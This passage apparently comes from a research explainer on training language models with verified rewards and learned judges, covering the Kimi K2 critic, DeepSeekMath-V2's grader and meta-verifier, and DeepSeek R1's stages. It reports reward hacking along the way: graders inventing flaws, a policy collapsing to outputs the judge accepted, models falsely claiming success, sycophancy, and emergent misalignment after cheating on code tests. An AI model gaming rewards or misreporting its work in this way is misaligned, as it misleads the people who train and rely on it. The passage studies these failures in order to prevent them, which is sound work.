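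A rubric that changes with the policy can close a loophole that a fixed rubric would reward until training ends. But the training target also moves, as it does when a model judges its own outputs. Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together risks feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the judge model.

### Kimi K2's critic

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that learns from verifiers where they exist and from its own judgments elsewhere. Moonshot AI tried to use the checkable tasks to keep those judgments accurate. On a general prompt, K2 writes several answers, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against three kinds of rubric: core values for the assistant, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular situations. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against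 its own leanings.

On these prompts, K2's training is a self-judged loop with written rules. The outside information comes through the critic, which Moonshot trained on human preference data before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the team kept updating the critic with K2's latest attempts at verifiable tasks, where a program can check the critic's judgment.

This could correct some errors. If K2 starts to favor long, confident answers, mathematics problems will supply examples in which the long, confident answer is wrong, but not examples of dull poems or of advice that flatters the reader. Moonshot says the method improved K2's creative writing and its understanding of what users want, among other skills, but its account of the critic doesn't compare it with one that stayed fixed or learned only from preferences.

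Training for instruction following used both kinds of judge on the same prompt. Programs checked constraints such as length, a language model judged constraints that required interpretation, and another check tested for false claims of having followed the instructions.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) compares training with and without a learned critic in a setting where every judgment can be tested. The policy proposes ideas for machine-learning experiments. Running an experiment shows how good the idea was but takes computing time, so the researchers trained a critic to judge ideas. They then trained two Qwen models with a budget of 10,000 real runs, either checking every attempt with a real run or using both real runs and the critic.

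| Type of task | 9B: start | 9B: every attempt checked | 9B: with critic | 35B: start | 35B: every attempt checked | 35B: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization and theory | 18.6 | 20.0 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 25.1 |
| Classical and adaptive learning | 17.0 | 19.8 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 29.9 |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 33.1 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Trustworthy learning | 22.6 | 31.1 | 33.2 | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.5 |

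The critic did clearly better in five of the eight comparisons and clearly worse in one. The scores were noisy, and two of the runs that checked every attempt ended well below their starting point, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In another test, a frozen critic supplied all the rewards and still gave the policy a useful signal. This supports using learned judges in place of resource-intensive checks on the same kind of task, but the experiments didn't test whether such a critic can judge a task that has no check.

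### A grader for proofs, and a grader for the grader

Proofs in ordinary language fall between the two kinds of task because they are right or wrong, but no program can decide which. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The model then listed the problems it found in each proof and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

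This reward depended only on the score. For a flawed proof, the grader could invent a mistake, give the right score, and earn full marks. The researchers therefore had mathematicians mark the grader's analyses as well, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those marks. The grader's new reward was

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}} .$$

A program computes $R_{\text{format}}$, which is 1 only if the analysis contains the required phrases and a score. Because the three parts of the reward are multiplied, an analysis with the right score and an invented mistake earns $1\times1\times0=0$, whereas averaging them would give it 0.67. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality marks, and the grader had been trained to get high marks from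 it, so the marks are not independent evidence that the analyses improved.

The proof writer also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),$$

where $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the closeness of the writer's own score to the grader's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the self-assessment. A writer that produces a fatally flawed proof and gives a good account of the flaw earns 0.24. If it claims the proof is complete, it earns nothing. For a proof with minor errors, a good self-assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of completeness at most 0.50.

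As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find and the grader needed new training labels. In the last two rounds, the labels came entirely from models. The system graded each new proof many times, used the meta-verifier to check any reported problems, and labeled the proof correct if none were confirmed. Proofs with unclear results were sent to mathematicians or removed from the data.

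As with averaging grades, repeating the check removes only chance mistakes. If the grader misses a flaw 90% of the time, 64 independent checks will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but a kind of flaw that the grader never recognizes will pass all 64. Gupta and Joshi describe a learned verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% after the model writing the answers became stronger.

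DeepSeek's system doesn't seem to have gone wrong in this way. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with the judgments of mathematicians, who also graded the final results. Using a long search with many attempts and gradings per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians were therefore involved at both the start and the end of the loop, which is more outside checking than most learned rewards get.

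### What carries over between tasks

The scores of DeepSeek's successive models help show whether training on verified tasks improves a model on other tasks. AIME 2024 is scored against an answer key, while a version of GPT-4 judges the conversation tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then rule-based checks | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
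| Dev1 | Base model, then a small set of worked examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then rule-based checks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Base model, then 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3, then checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most informative because it added only training on verified tasks. The AIME score rose by 15 points. One conversation score rose by 5.7 points and the other fell by 3.8, so there was little sign of general benefit or harm.

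*Tulu 3* reports a similar result. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the verified stage raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6% and the AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 34.5%, but the average on six safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, but those models tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

Skills can fail to carry over even between closely related tasks. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Without training in judging its own work, their proof-writing model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found the mistakes.

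A faulty check on a verified task can cause harm beyond that task. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, a small Llama model's score on ARC-C, a school science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with an unreliable rule-based checker. The emergent misalignment that followed cheating on code tests is a more worrying example.

DeepSeek's last training stage combined verified rewards with learned preference rewards, and the model's verified skills did not decline. Its two conversation scores rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points, its AIME score rose slightly, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. But DeepSeek had limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because longer training with them had done damage, so these results show only that brief use of them is safe.

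### Whether checks steady the learned part

Learned judges can fail quickly during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a language model judged the answers and more than 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. The researchers could recognize these failures because the problems had known answers. When the task is to give advice, a policy can exploit a judge's mistakes just as easily, and the mistakes are much harder to notice.

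Verified tasks in the same training run could counteract some of this. Suppose a policy learns from the reward model to write shorter reasoning and a more confident conclusion. If the habit spreads to mathematics, it lowers accuracy there, and the reward based on the answer key discourages it. The fall in Codeforces results shows that at least some exploits of a reward model damage verified skills. But the answer key does not penalize an exploit that leaves mathematics unaffected, such as agreeing with users' opinions. To counteract that kind of drift, a reward has to measure the quality that is getting worse. This fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, which was that a new reward from user ratings helped weaken the signal holding sycophancy in check.

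The weighting also matters, because a reward model's bias, like the one Wilson and colleagues measured, applies to every general prompt and doesn't average out. Adding verified prompts would shrink the biased share of each update, but would cancel the bias only if they happened to push the model in the opposite direction.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same general prompts with the same reward model, and add verified tasks for only one copy. People would grade both copies' general answers at intervals, to see whether the reward model's scores diverge from the human grades later in one copy than in the other. DeepSeek's account of R1 and Moonshot's account of the K2 critic don't include this comparison. The Tulu team's experiment with added scores was controlled, but it covered only prompts that already had a check.
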